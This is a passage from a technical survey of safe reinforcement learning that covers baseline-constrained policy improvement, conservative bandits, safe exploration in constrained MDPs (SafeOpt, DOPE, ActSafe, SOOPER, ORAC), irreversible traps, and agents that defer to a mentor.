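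SPIBB's safety theorem doesn't explain these results. For the grid, keeping the theorem's error term below 0.1 with a failure probability of 5% would take a threshold of about 33 million records, but the experiments used thresholds of around 5 to 20. The variant has no such theorem, yet it was usually the safer of the two. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) softens the cutoff and reports better safety and average performance at a threshold of 10.

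*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) criticises methods that stay close to the recorded policy, and lists SPIBB among similar methods. Such methods amount to imitation with small deviations, and may not find the best policy even with unlimited data. This objection is weaker for SPIBB, which stops restricting an action once its count reaches the threshold. But if the baseline also collected the data, the objection does apply to actions the baseline never takes. These actions have no records, so SPIBB copies their probability of zero however much data there is.

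### Relative pessimism

Counting is difficult when states are images or joint angles. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the comparison with a baseline to neural networks without using counts. In their method, ATAC, one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their values. The critic looks for the estimates *f* that make the new policy π look worst compared with the recorded actions:

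$$
f^{\pi} \in \arg\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big] + \beta\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,f)
$$

Here *f*(*s*, π) is the estimated value of what π would do in state *s*, and *f*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of the recorded action. The term 𝓔 is large when the estimates conflict with the recorded rewards and transitions, and β sets its weight. The policy then maximises the expected difference between the two values.

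If π copies the policy that collected the data, the difference is zero for any critic. The learner can therefore always score zero, and a positive score means that π improves on that policy, provided that the critic can represent the true values. This argument holds for every β. At β = 0, rewards don't affect the critic and the method becomes imitation, so a designer can start there and raise β gradually. With limited data, the guarantee also includes a statistical error, which grows with β.

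Cheng and colleagues compared ATAC with a version that minimises the new policy's absolute value. On the twelve D4RL walking and running datasets, the recorded policies averaged 34.7, the absolute version 56.5 and ATAC 68.4. In one test with a hopping robot, ATAC beat the recorded policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version did so only within a narrow range. But Cheng and colleagues tuned β in the true environment for their main results, as Ni and colleagues did with NEUBAY.

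ATAC failed on robot-hand data that came from people or from policies trained to imitate them. On one task, moving a ball to a target, the human data score 86.1 and ATAC scores 0.1. None of the other offline methods beat the recorded behaviour on these datasets either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their networks could not represent the policy that produced the data. If so, the learner can't fall back on the baseline, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

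### Exploring on a budget

A baseline can also limit the cost of exploration. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. If the baseline arm earns $\mu_0$ per round on average and the agent may lose a fraction α, its budget after *t* rounds is

$$
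Z_t = \text{expected reward so far} - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t
$$

and must never fall below zero. Suppose the baseline earns 0.6 and α is 0.1. Each baseline round adds 0.06 to the budget, so 100 rounds add 6. A round that earns nothing uses up 0.54, so the agent can afford 11 of them. If it already knows that an arm earns at least 0.5, a round costs at most 0.04, and the same budget pays for 150.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, places optimism inside this pessimistic budget:

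1. Find the arm with the highest upper confidence bound.
2. Calculate what the budget would be after pulling it, using lower confidence bounds for every arm except the baseline, whose mean is known.
3. Pull the arm if the result is at least zero. Otherwise pull the baseline arm.

As the agent learns that an arm is good, the arm's lower bound rises and the budget recovers without any more baseline rounds. With probability 1 − δ, the guarantee holds at every point in the run. It adds regret of order *K*/(α$\mu_0$) for *K* new arms, up to a logarithmic factor. Saving up the whole budget before exploring is simpler, but it multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(α$\mu_0$), or 17 in this example. Some extra regret is unavoidable, because every algorithm that meets the guarantee has regret of at least a constant times *K*/(α$\mu_0$) on some problem.

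In simulations, the baseline had an expected reward of 0.5, one new arm had 0.6, and three had 0.4. Averaged over about 4,000 runs with α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB. A competing algorithm had lower regret but violated the baseline constraint in early rounds.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the budget to problems where the available actions change from round to round, such as choosing an offer for each customer. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) studies a stricter constraint, under which every round must earn at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's expected reward. Surplus reward from earlier rounds no longer counts, so the agent can never try an arm that might earn nothing. It can still learn from small changes to the baseline action, because similar actions have similar rewards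 in a linear bandit.

### When the promise is worth little

A guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline helps little if the baseline is bad. Laroche and colleagues tested baselines of varying quality on randomly generated problems with 50 states. With a poor baseline, greedy learning was safe and performed better on average, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. SPIBB's protection was most valuable when the baseline was already close to the best policy and left little to improve, because only SPIBB then remained close to safe in the worst 1% of runs.

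SPIBB's safety also depends on which policy collected the data. When a random policy rather than the baseline collected the grid data, SPIBB was no longer completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 recorded episodes.

Repeated improvement weakens the promise further. If each accepted policy becomes the next baseline and may be 10% worse than the last, ten updates could leave only 35% of the original performance. The chance of a statistical error also grows with each round. Thomas and colleagues originally stated that the chance of accepting a bad policy over any number of rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to *k*δ for *k* rounds. With δ = 5%, the risk over ten rounds is therefore up to 50% instead of 10%, and at 20 rounds the bound reaches 100%. If the tests were independent, the risk over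 ten rounds would be at most 40%, but Thomas leaves open whether that figure holds, because all the rounds use the same training data. A user who plans ten updates can keep the total risk at 5% by allowing each one only 0.5%, but each update then needs stronger evidence to pass.

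## Optimism about reward, pessimism about harm: safe exploration

A guarantee that an agent will do no worse than a baseline accounts for harm only as lost reward. But a delivery robot that knocks somebody over and arrives early may earn more reward than a careful one that arrives late. Researchers therefore often record harm as a separate quantity, called *cost*. The agent can then be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, exploring only where the worst plausible harm is acceptable.

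### Constrained Markov decision processes

A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process that also has a cost for every action in every state, and a budget *d* for the total cost. If $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ are the expected total reward and cost of a policy π, the problem is

$$
\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d
$$

*Safe exploration* also requires every policy that the agent runs while learning to stay within the budget.

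*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) points out that separating reward from harm stops an agent from achieving high reward through harmful behaviour. If the reward included a penalty of 10 per collision, an agent would accept a collision for a gain of 11. With a separate budget for collisions, no gain justifies exceeding the limit. Collisions within the budget carry no penalty, however, so the agent may use up the whole budget for a slightly higher reward.

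The budget applies to the average cost. Suppose a fast route earns 10 at a cost of 8, a slow route earns 4 at a cost of 2, and the budget is 5. The best policy picks each route with probability one half. It averages a reward of 7 and a cost of 5, although half of its trips cost 8. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, note that the best policy may have to randomise and that ordinary dynamic programming doesn't work here, so they use linear programming.

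Many methods for these problems don't explore safely. *Primal-dual* methods add the cost to the objective with a weight that rises when the agent exceeds the budget. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) describes them as prone to violations and oscillation, and adds that most penalty methods react only after a violation. Some guarantees cover only the average over all the policies tried. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) points out that policies under the budget can then offset policies over it. With a budget of 10, an agent that alternates between costs of 0 and 20 would pass. The paper's own guarantee covers the final policy, to within a small error, but not earlier ones.

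A stricter rule uses the confidence set ℱ twice:

$$
\max_{\pi}\max_{f\in\mathcal F} J_r(\pi,f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f'\in\mathcal F} J_c(\pi,f') \le d
$$

Both inner maxima are taken over models, but the first is optimistic because it maximizes reward, and the second is pessimistic because it maximizes cost. They can select different models, so a robot may assume good grip when it calculates its reward and poor grip when it calculates its cost. Conservative UCB, from the previous section, has a similar structure, with lost revenue in place of cost.

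### Expanding a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a bandit algorithm in which one unknown score measures both reward and safety. The agent looks for the option with the highest score but must never try one whose score is below a threshold *h*. It starts with at least one option it knows to be safe, and it knows that similar options have similar scores. A Gaussian process gives a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound *u* on each option's score.

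Suppose the options are doses of a medicine, the score is the patient's comfort, and the threshold is 0. Comfort changes by at most 2 per unit of dose. So far, the data show that comfort at dose 3 is between 4 and 6. Each round has four steps:

1. Certify every option that must be safe even if the lower bound is exact. Dose 5 is two units from dose 3, so its comfort is at least 4 − 2 × 2 = 0. Doses 1 to 5 are therefore safe.
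2. Find the *expanders*, which are certified options that might prove further options safe. Dose 3 is one, because if its comfort turned out to be 6, dose 6 would be safe too.
3. Find the *potential maximisers*, which are certified options whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound.
4. Among the expanders and potential maximisers, try the option with the widest interval.

The test in step 2 is optimistic, but it only determines which certified dose to try next, so an optimistic mistake wastes a trial without harming anyone.

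Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that picks the highest upper bound among the options certified as safe. On random test functions, this rule sometimes stopped at a mediocre option because the options at the edge of the safe set had low scores. It never tried them, so it gained no information about the options beyond them. Besides restricting its optimism to a safe set, an agent must therefore also test unrewarding options that could enlarge the set.

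With high probability, SafeOpt tries only safe options and eventually finds one within ε of the best it can safely reach. That option may be much worse than the best overall. If doses 8 to 10 are harmful and dose 12 is excellent, SafeOpt never finds dose 12, because it would have to cross the harmful range to get there.

Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on muscle responses to spinal stimulation in injured rats. Ordinary UCB soon chose options below the threshold, while SafeOpt very rarely did. For a user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, UCB's fourth suggestion was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold, while SafeOpt's first four suggestions all scored above it. The simpler safe rule did nearly as well as SafeOpt in both applications, so expansion mattered less there than on the random functions.

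*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses the same approach to tune flight controllers, starting from one safe setting. Later versions separate reward from safety. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) first expands the safe set, then looks for the best option inside it. The algorithm in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) spends a fixed number of rounds on random options from a known safe set. After that, it always picks the option with the highest upper bound on reward among those it has certified as safe.

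### From single choices to whole policies

In a sequential task, the agent has to certify policies, and the cost of a policy depends on where its actions lead. DOPE handles this for problems with a small number of states. It needs a baseline policy with a known expected cost $C_b$ below the budget *C*. The agent runs the baseline for a fixed number of episodes to collect data. In every later episode, it calculates a new policy with three adjustments:

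- It adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions.
- It adds a penalty to their cost.
- It plans with the most favourable transition probabilities within the margins of error.

The third adjustment could make a dangerous policy appear to have a low cost, so Bura and colleagues make the cost penalty large enough to cover that error too. But if the best policy uses nearly the whole budget, the penalty pushes its estimated cost over the budget, and the agent can't choose it yet. To keep the agent exploring, the reward bonus has to be larger than usual, and it grows as $C_b$ approaches *C*.

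With high probability, no policy that DOPE runs exceeds the budget, and its regret over *K* episodes is of order

$$
\frac{S H^3}{C - C_b}\sqrt{A K}
$$

up to logarithmic factors, for *S* states, *A* actions and episodes of *H* steps. An earlier algorithm, OptCMDP, is optimistic about cost as well as reward. Its regret also grows with √*K*, but so does its limit on total violations.

In one simulation, an agent streamed video to a device and could use a fast connection for an average of at most five of the ten steps in an episode. OptCMDP learned fastest but broke the limit repeatedly. OptPessLP, which uses a cost penalty and a reward bonus but not the favourable transition probabilities, stayed within the limit but kept returning to the baseline and learned very slowly. DOPE, which also uses those probabilities, never broke the limit and learned much faster than OptPessLP, so the cautious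 agent needed this extra optimism to learn at a useful speed. However, the formula for the length of the safe start gives about 550,000 baseline episodes for this small problem, ignoring constants and logarithms.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to continuous states and actions. For a set number of episodes, the agent ignores reward and runs the certified policy it expects to reveal most about the dynamics. As its uncertainty shrinks, it can certify more policies. It then maximises reward within the enlarged set. The theorem guarantees safety in every episode and a final policy that is nearly optimal among those the agent can safely reach. But the number of episodes required in the first phase grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the episode length multiplies that number by 64 or more.

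On a simulated pendulum, ActSafe incurred no cost while learning. A variant that relied on the model's average prediction incurred some cost but ended with a higher reward. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks and let every method first collect data for 200,000 steps with no safety requirement. After that, ActSafe violated the budget much less than the other methods. On three tasks with rare rewards, it did far better than an agent that pursued only reward, and it exceeded the budget once.

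### SOOPER

ActSafe's agent may earn very little reward during its first phase. But SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, explores, expands and earns reward at the same time. It starts with a *policy prior*, a cautious policy that stays within the budget under every model the agent initially considers plausible. A designer can train this policy in a simulator or on recorded data.

SOOPER first estimates how much the prior would cost if it took over. The worst plausible model is too hard to find, so the algorithm uses the average model and adds a penalty for uncertainty:

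$$
Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}\gamma^{k}\big(c_k + \lambda\,\sigma_k\big)\Big]
$$

This is the predicted cost of taking action *a* in state *s* and following the prior afterwards. Here $c_k$ is the cost at step *k*, and $\sigma_k$ is the model's uncertainty about where that step leads. If λ is large enough, *Q* is an upper bound on the true expected cost. Before each action, the agent checks whether

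$$
\text{cost so far} + \gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t) < d
$$

If the condition holds, the agent takes the action that its learned policy proposes. Otherwise the prior chooses the action.

Suppose the budget is 10, with no discounting. The car has already incurred a cost of 4 when the learned policy proposes a shortcut. Taking the shortcut and then handing over to the prior policy would add at most 5, for a total of 9, so the car takes it. The shortcut adds 2, which brings the accumulated cost to 6. For the next proposed action, the bound is 4.5. The total of 10.5 would exceed the budget, so the prior policy takes over. If more data later reduce that bound to 3.5, the total would be 9.5 and the same action would be allowed.

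The method stays safe because the agent takes a learned action only if it could safely hand over control immediately afterwards. The proof holds for any learned policy, even a reckless one.

SOOPER uses optimism in planning. It trains its learned policy on imagined episodes inside the model, where a collision does no harm. An imagined episode ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what the prior would earn from that state. The agent also receives a bonus in proportion to the model's uncertainty. If the agent has earned 3 when the prior takes over, and the estimate for the prior is 2, the episode is worth 5 plus any bonus. A slower route that is worth 8 and never triggers the prior is better. The policy therefore learns to stay within the budget without planning for the cost explicitly.

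Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost stays within the budget and the total regret over *N* episodes is at most of order

$$
\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}
$$

where Γ measures how much the agent could still learn about the dynamics from that many episodes. The average loss per episode shrinks to zero if Γ grows more slowly than *N* to the power 1/7, as it does for very smooth dynamics. Unlike ActSafe's guarantee, this one covers the reward earned during learning.

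The simulated experiments included robots from the RWRL benchmark, navigation tasks from SafetyGym and a model race car. In each of the main tests, the prior came from a simulator whose physics differed from the test environment's, for example in the length of a pole or the strength of a motor. SOOPER stayed within the budget on every task, and on each one it matched or beat every other method that also stayed within the budget. On a SafetyGym task, it improved on a prior trained on two million recorded steps without exceeding the budget.

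Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting with a prior from a simple simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward and kept the average cost within the budget throughout. It also improved a prior trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car. The results are encouraging for a method with a safety proof, although five runs are too few to reveal rare failures.

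### Varying pessimism and optimism separately

SOOPER has one setting, λ, for pessimism and another for the size of the exploration bonus. Wendl and colleagues varied each on a task in which a cart must swing up a pole without leaving a permitted range. Raising λ made the agent keep to the budget more reliably and reduced the reward only slightly.

An intermediate optimism bonus worked best. When the bonus was too small, the agent explored too little to enlarge the set of safe behaviour, and when it was too large, the agent spent its episodes on unfamiliar states that earned little reward. The size of the bonus mattered less in longer runs, because the agent had more time to make up the reward it had lost by exploring too much.

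Other tests changed the design itself. When imagined episodes no longer ended at the handover, costs stayed high on the cart task and the simulated car, because the policy got no signal that the prior had intervened. Replacing the planner with a standard constrained method, but keeping the check before each action, still gave safe learning, though it was slower and reached a lower reward. The check therefore provides the safety, and the planner makes learning faster and increases the reward.

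The prior also helps the agent explore. In one navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal. Agents that started from the old policy learned the new task, while those that started from scratch had not learned it after 200 episodes, even with a safe policy to fall back on.

### Optimism about cost

Pessimism about cost can stop an agent from finding a safe solution. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually costs 2, but there is a 15% chance of a guard, which raises the cost to 20. The long route always costs 4. The agent must keep the average cost of its worst 5% of episodes at or below 5, so only the long route is acceptable. An agent that considers only the average over all episodes takes the short route, whose average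 cost of 4.7 is within the limit.

WCSAC, a standard risk-averse method, often took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that it overestimated the cost of the long route and so explored that route too little to correct the estimate. The min-min agent in the first section fails for the same reason.

The ORAC algorithm explores with an upper bound on reward and a lower bound on cost. Suppose the estimated cost of an action is 12, give or take 5, and the limit is 10. SOOPER would use 17 and reject the action. ORAC uses 7, which is under the limit, and therefore gives cost less weight when choosing how to explore. But ORAC still measures cost by the average of the worst outcomes, so it is pessimistic about chance while being optimistic about uncertainty in its estimates. This combination resembles the max-min design. SOOPER is pessimistic about uncertainty in its estimates and averages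 over chance.

In the maze, when the chance of a guard was 15%, ORAC found the long route in all ten training runs, while WCSAC found it in six. At 10%, ORAC found it in eight runs and WCSAC in three. The gains on larger tasks were less consistent. In the table, "tail cost" is the average cost of the worst half, quarter or 5% of episodes. CityLearn is a simulation in which the agent manages a building's energy supply during power cuts.

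| Task | Tail | Limit | WCSAC reward | ORAC reward | WCSAC tail cost | ORAC tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Half | 10 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1 | Quarter | 10 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1 | Half | 10 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1 | Quarter | 10 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn | 5% | 720 | −1,418 | −1,299 | 700 | 703 |

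Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The costs also come from tests of the trained policies, so they don't show how much harm the agents did while learning. McCarthy and colleagues say plainly that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a safe policy at deployment. Nothing in the algorithm limits violations during training. In the maze, an agent can keep trying the short route and pay 20 whenever it meets the guard. That is acceptable in a simulator. (RHC-UCRL, the constrained version of RH-UCRL, makes a similar trade when it uses an optimistic estimate for safety.)

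### What the safety proofs assume

All the methods with a safety proof need somebody to supply a safe starting point. Ensuring safety without prior knowledge is unrealistic, according to As and colleagues. A simulator can provide a safe policy only if its errors are within the margin the designer allowed for, and recorded data can provide one only if somebody has already acted in the environment. ActSafe, for example, used 200,000 unrestricted steps. The starting policy doesn't have to perform well, though. In one SafetyGym task, SOOPER reached the same final performance from three starting policies with different degrees of caution.

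Calibration matters more for cost than for reward. If the error margins are too narrow, an optimistic agent may miss a good option, but an agent that relies on those margins for safety may cause harm. In the dose example, suppose comfort can actually change by 3 per unit instead of 2. Dose 5 could then have a comfort of 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, although SafeOpt has certified it. The proofs for ActSafe and SOOPER assume calibrated models, which an ensemble of neural networks doesn't guarantee. SOOPER's theorem also requires a very large λ. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, a margin of two standard deviations, noise of 0.1 and costs of at most 1, λ would be 5,940.

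Even a perfectly calibrated agent only keeps its *expected* cost within the budget. If a crash costs 100 and the budget is 1, the agent can take a 1% chance of crashing in every episode, which averages ten crashes per 1,000 episodes. Wendl and colleagues leave for future work two extensions that matter if a crash destroys the robot: limits on the probability of reaching particular states, and learning without resets between episodes.

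The proofs also depend on the cost function. SafeOpt's agent observes the quantity that has to stay above the threshold. ActSafe's theory and SOOPER's main proof assume that the agent knows the cost function. DOPE learns costs from experience, and so does SOOPER in its experiments, where it can add a margin for uncertainty about the cost. But both only estimate costs that the environment provides. If a harm isn't part of the cost function, the agent observes a cost of zero whenever it causes that harm.

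The real car's cost function penalises leaving the arena and hitting any of the three tyres, with collisions weighted by the car's kinetic energy. Suppose the arena also contained a fragile instrument that the function left out. At first, the car might avoid it by accident, because the prior takes a wide route and the uncertainty penalty raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar ground. But the exploration bonus draws the learned policy towards that ground. Each time the car hits the instrument, the recorded cost is zero, and the estimate that the area is safe becomes more certain. The prior then intervenes less often, so any protection it gave against the unlisted harm also disappears. Raising λ only delays this, because λ multiplies an uncertainty that shrinks with every visit.

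## Irreversible mistakes and asking a mentor

The safe exploration methods in the previous section limit an agent's average harm, and many of them let it start each episode afresh. But an agent that runs only once can enter a *trap*, a state from which it can never recover its lost value. A single bad action can then lose the agent all the reward it could have received afterwards.

### A trap in the earlier example

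In the first section's example, action A gave a reward of 0.6 per round, while action B gave at least 0.8 under hypothesis 1 and at most 0.2 under hypothesis 2. Suppose that under hypothesis 2, playing B leaves the agent with a reward of 0 forever. The run lasts 100 rounds, and we take B's reward under hypothesis 1 to be 0.8 per round.

Playing A throughout yields 60. Switching to B yields 80 if hypothesis 1 is true and nothing otherwise, so a planner that averages over the hypotheses tries B only if it gives hypothesis 1 a probability above 75%. A longer run doesn't lower this threshold, because the possible gain and the possible loss grow in proportion. In the original example, a long enough run justified trying B for almost any probability of hypothesis 1, because the agent could go back to A.

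An optimistic agent tries B even if hypothesis 1 has a probability of only 1%, as long as the data haven't excluded it. Its expected total is then 0.8 instead of 60. The max-min agent makes the same choice, because hypothesis 1 guarantees 0.8 per round from B. Its pessimism within each hypothesis doesn't help, because the danger comes from choosing between hypotheses, which it does optimistically. A min-min agent stays with A.

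Better exploration can't solve this problem. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two environments with two actions each. In the first, one action gives a reward of 1 per round and the other leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking the trap, so every algorithm loses reward in proportion to the length of the run in at least one of them. An agent that tosses a coin once and sticks with the chosen action loses half the reward, on average, in both.

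Most regret bounds avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the agent can recover. UCRL2 assumes a finite diameter, which rules out traps, and episodic methods return the agent to its starting state. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to compare the agent only with the best policy from the state it has reached.

### Acting optimally inside a trap

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, use this last standard for an optimistic agent in very general environments, which may depend on the whole history. The agent has a finite list of candidate environments. In the simplest case these involve no chance, and the agent proceeds as follows:

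1. Among the candidates that fit the history so far, choose the one that offers the highest value.
2. Follow the best policy for that candidate.
3. When an observation contradicts it, delete every candidate that no longer fits and go back to step 1.

Contradictions must stop eventually, because the list is finite. From then on the agent receives what its chosen candidate promised. The true environment is still on the list and offered no more than that, so the agent is acting optimally even if its candidate is false. For *m* candidates, the number of steps at which its value is more than ε below the best achievable is at most

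$$
\frac{m}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}
$$

With ten candidates, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 460 steps. If the candidates involve chance, the agent drops any candidate that gives the history a much lower probability than the best-fitting one does, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

All of this holds even if the environment has traps. An agent that plays B under hypothesis 2 ends up in a state where every action yields 0, so anything it does next counts as optimal.

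Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of this standard. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero, and weakly so if its average shortfall does. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens to an agent that meets either version in every computable environment. They assume that no course of action in the true environment approaches maximal reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or eventually moves out of the agent's reach. (For the weak version, the agent may still get opportunities to cause the event, but only increasingly rarely.)

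The event they have in mind is the agent's own destruction. If the agent can no longer bring that about, they call it incapacitated, because an agent in the physical world with no means of destroying itself can't do much else either. They point out that psychiatric hospitals know even a pen gives people this capacity.

The proof shows that such an agent must try everything. Suppose it has tried some behaviour 100 times and then stops. Some computable environment would have looked the same so far but would give maximal reward forever after the next try. The agent must do well in that environment too, so it can't stop permanently as long as the opportunity keeps coming up. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000.

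The theorem applies to a posterior sampling agent and to two others, BayesExp and Inq, that explore to gain information, because all three are guaranteed to do well in every computable environment. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent has this guarantee only for the environments on its list, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It can stop exploring, but it may enter a trap first if doing so looks best under a promising candidate environment.

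A Bayesian planner can also stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of ½, and another gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. Under their prior, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failure at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward is below 1%, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent gives up and may miss a large reward, which they consider reasonable in a dangerous world.

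A forum post introducing the result, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, concludes that an agent should leave all exploration to a person or another trusted party. The paper's agent, Mentee, works this way. It usually maximises its average expected reward, but it sometimes lets a mentor act, more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In the limit, it gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. In a simple test environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and earlier asymptotically optimal agents.

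### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace Mentee's averaging with pessimism across models. Their agent starts with prior probabilities for a countable class of world-models and a countable class of mentor-models, which are guesses about the mentor's policy. It updates both by Bayes' rule. Each step then goes as follows:

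1. Rank the world-models by probability, and take them from the top until together they cover more than a share β of the total.
2. Find the policy whose worst expected value over these top models is highest. Call that value *Y*.
3. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities. Let *X* be the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
4. Draw a positive random number *Z*, for example between 0 and 2.
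5. Let the mentor act if *X* > *Y* + *Z*, or if *Y* is zero. Otherwise follow the policy from step 2.

Suppose β is 95% and hypothesis 1 has a probability of 90%. Both hypotheses are among the top models, so B has a worst-case value of 0 and the agent prefers A, which is worth 0.6. If the agent is sure that the mentor would play B, it draws hypothesis 1 90% of the time and gets *X* = 0.8. It then defers if *Z* is below 0.2, which happens 10% of the time, so its chance of deferring is 9% per round. If the mentor plays B and receives 0.8, this refutes hypothesis 2 and the agent can play B by itself. If the mentor plays A, the agent expects less from asking and asks less often.

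This agent plays B on its own initiative only when the probability of hypothesis 1 is above 95%. It is more careful than the averaging planner, whose threshold was 75%, but at this setting it still accepts a risk of almost 5%.

Cohen and Hutter prove three main results. In the limit, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. Its probability of deferring falls to zero. The third result concerns events that have never happened before. For such an event *E*, let μ_E be a "doomed twin" of the true environment μ, a model that agrees with μ until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If *w*(μ_E) is the twin's prior probability,

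$$
\Pr[\text{the agent's own action causes } E \text{ for the first time}] \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}
$$

As long as *E* hasn't happened, the twin predicts the data exactly as well as the truth does, so no evidence can count against it. With β close enough to 1, the twin stays among the top models, and it gives any action that causes *E* a value of zero. The agent therefore picks another action, or defers if every option is worth zero. If the twin has a prior probability of 1 in 100,000, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 99.99999%.

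The designers don't have to describe *E* or even think of it. The model class only has to contain the twin, which it does if a computer can recognise *E* within the time and memory limits that define the class. The proof that asymptotically optimal agents must try everything also uses a twin that agrees with the truth so far, but this twin predicts maximal reward after the next try. Those agents try everything because they can't rule out untested possibilities, which is also why the pessimistic agent doesn't try anything new.

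The theorem applies to breakthroughs as well as disasters. If nobody has ever cured a disease, the first cure is also unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will leave it to the mentor.

The theorem also covers only the action that finally causes the event. Cohen and Hutter consider a mentor who picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½. Whatever the value of β, the agent improves on the mentor by learning to pick heads more than half the time. But an outside observer will then eventually become 99% sure that the coin is biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. If the theorem applies to this event, the choice that finally convinces the observer must almost always be the mentor's, even though the agent's earlier choices provided most of the evidence.

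### What the guarantees assume

The agent's class of models must contain the true environment. If B doesn't destroy the agent in any model in the class, B looks best under every top model, and no value of β protects the agent. Cohen and Hutter suggest using the class of all models that a computer could simulate in principle. This makes the assumption much weaker, but the calculation becomes infeasible.

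Even with a small class, their algorithm goes through every possible future up to its planning horizon. With two actions, ten observations and two reward levels, each step has 40 possible outcomes. For γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the algorithm must plan 22 steps ahead, which gives about 10³⁵ futures. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an idealisation that might inspire practical approximations. The results on reward and deferral hold only in the limit, so a designer can't use them to predict how long the agent will depend on its mentor.

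Combining a set of models with a maximin policy looks a lot like infra-Bayesianism, and Cohen suggested to Kosoy in an online exchange that they had been thinking along similar lines. After reading the paper, Kosoy replied that the two approaches were very different, because Cohen and Hutter use pessimism to avoid traps and assume realizability, whereas infra-Bayesianism drops that assumption and is, to a first approximation, unrelated to traps. Cohen answered that the rule for choosing actions is similar even though the theorems assume realizability. Kosoy agreed that both approaches use maximin and that someone might find a way to merge them.

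The modified example supports Kosoy's distinction. An infra-Bayesian agent averages the worst cases of its hypotheses, so it plays B whenever hypothesis 1 has a probability above 75%, just like an ordinary Bayesian. If a single hypothesis permitted both outcomes, the agent would always avoid B, but then it would never learn whether B is safe.

### Learning from what an advisor avoids

Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps its beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about the mentor, so it doesn't conclude that B is dangerous if the mentor refuses to play it. In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor, so the advisor's choices are evidence about the environment.

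Kosoy assumes that the advisor always avoids traps and picks an optimal action with probability at least some ε. Beyond that, the advisor may perform poorly. The agent picks a hypothesis by posterior sampling and finds that hypothesis's best action at each step. It takes that action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the advisor might take the same action. Otherwise it lets the advisor choose.

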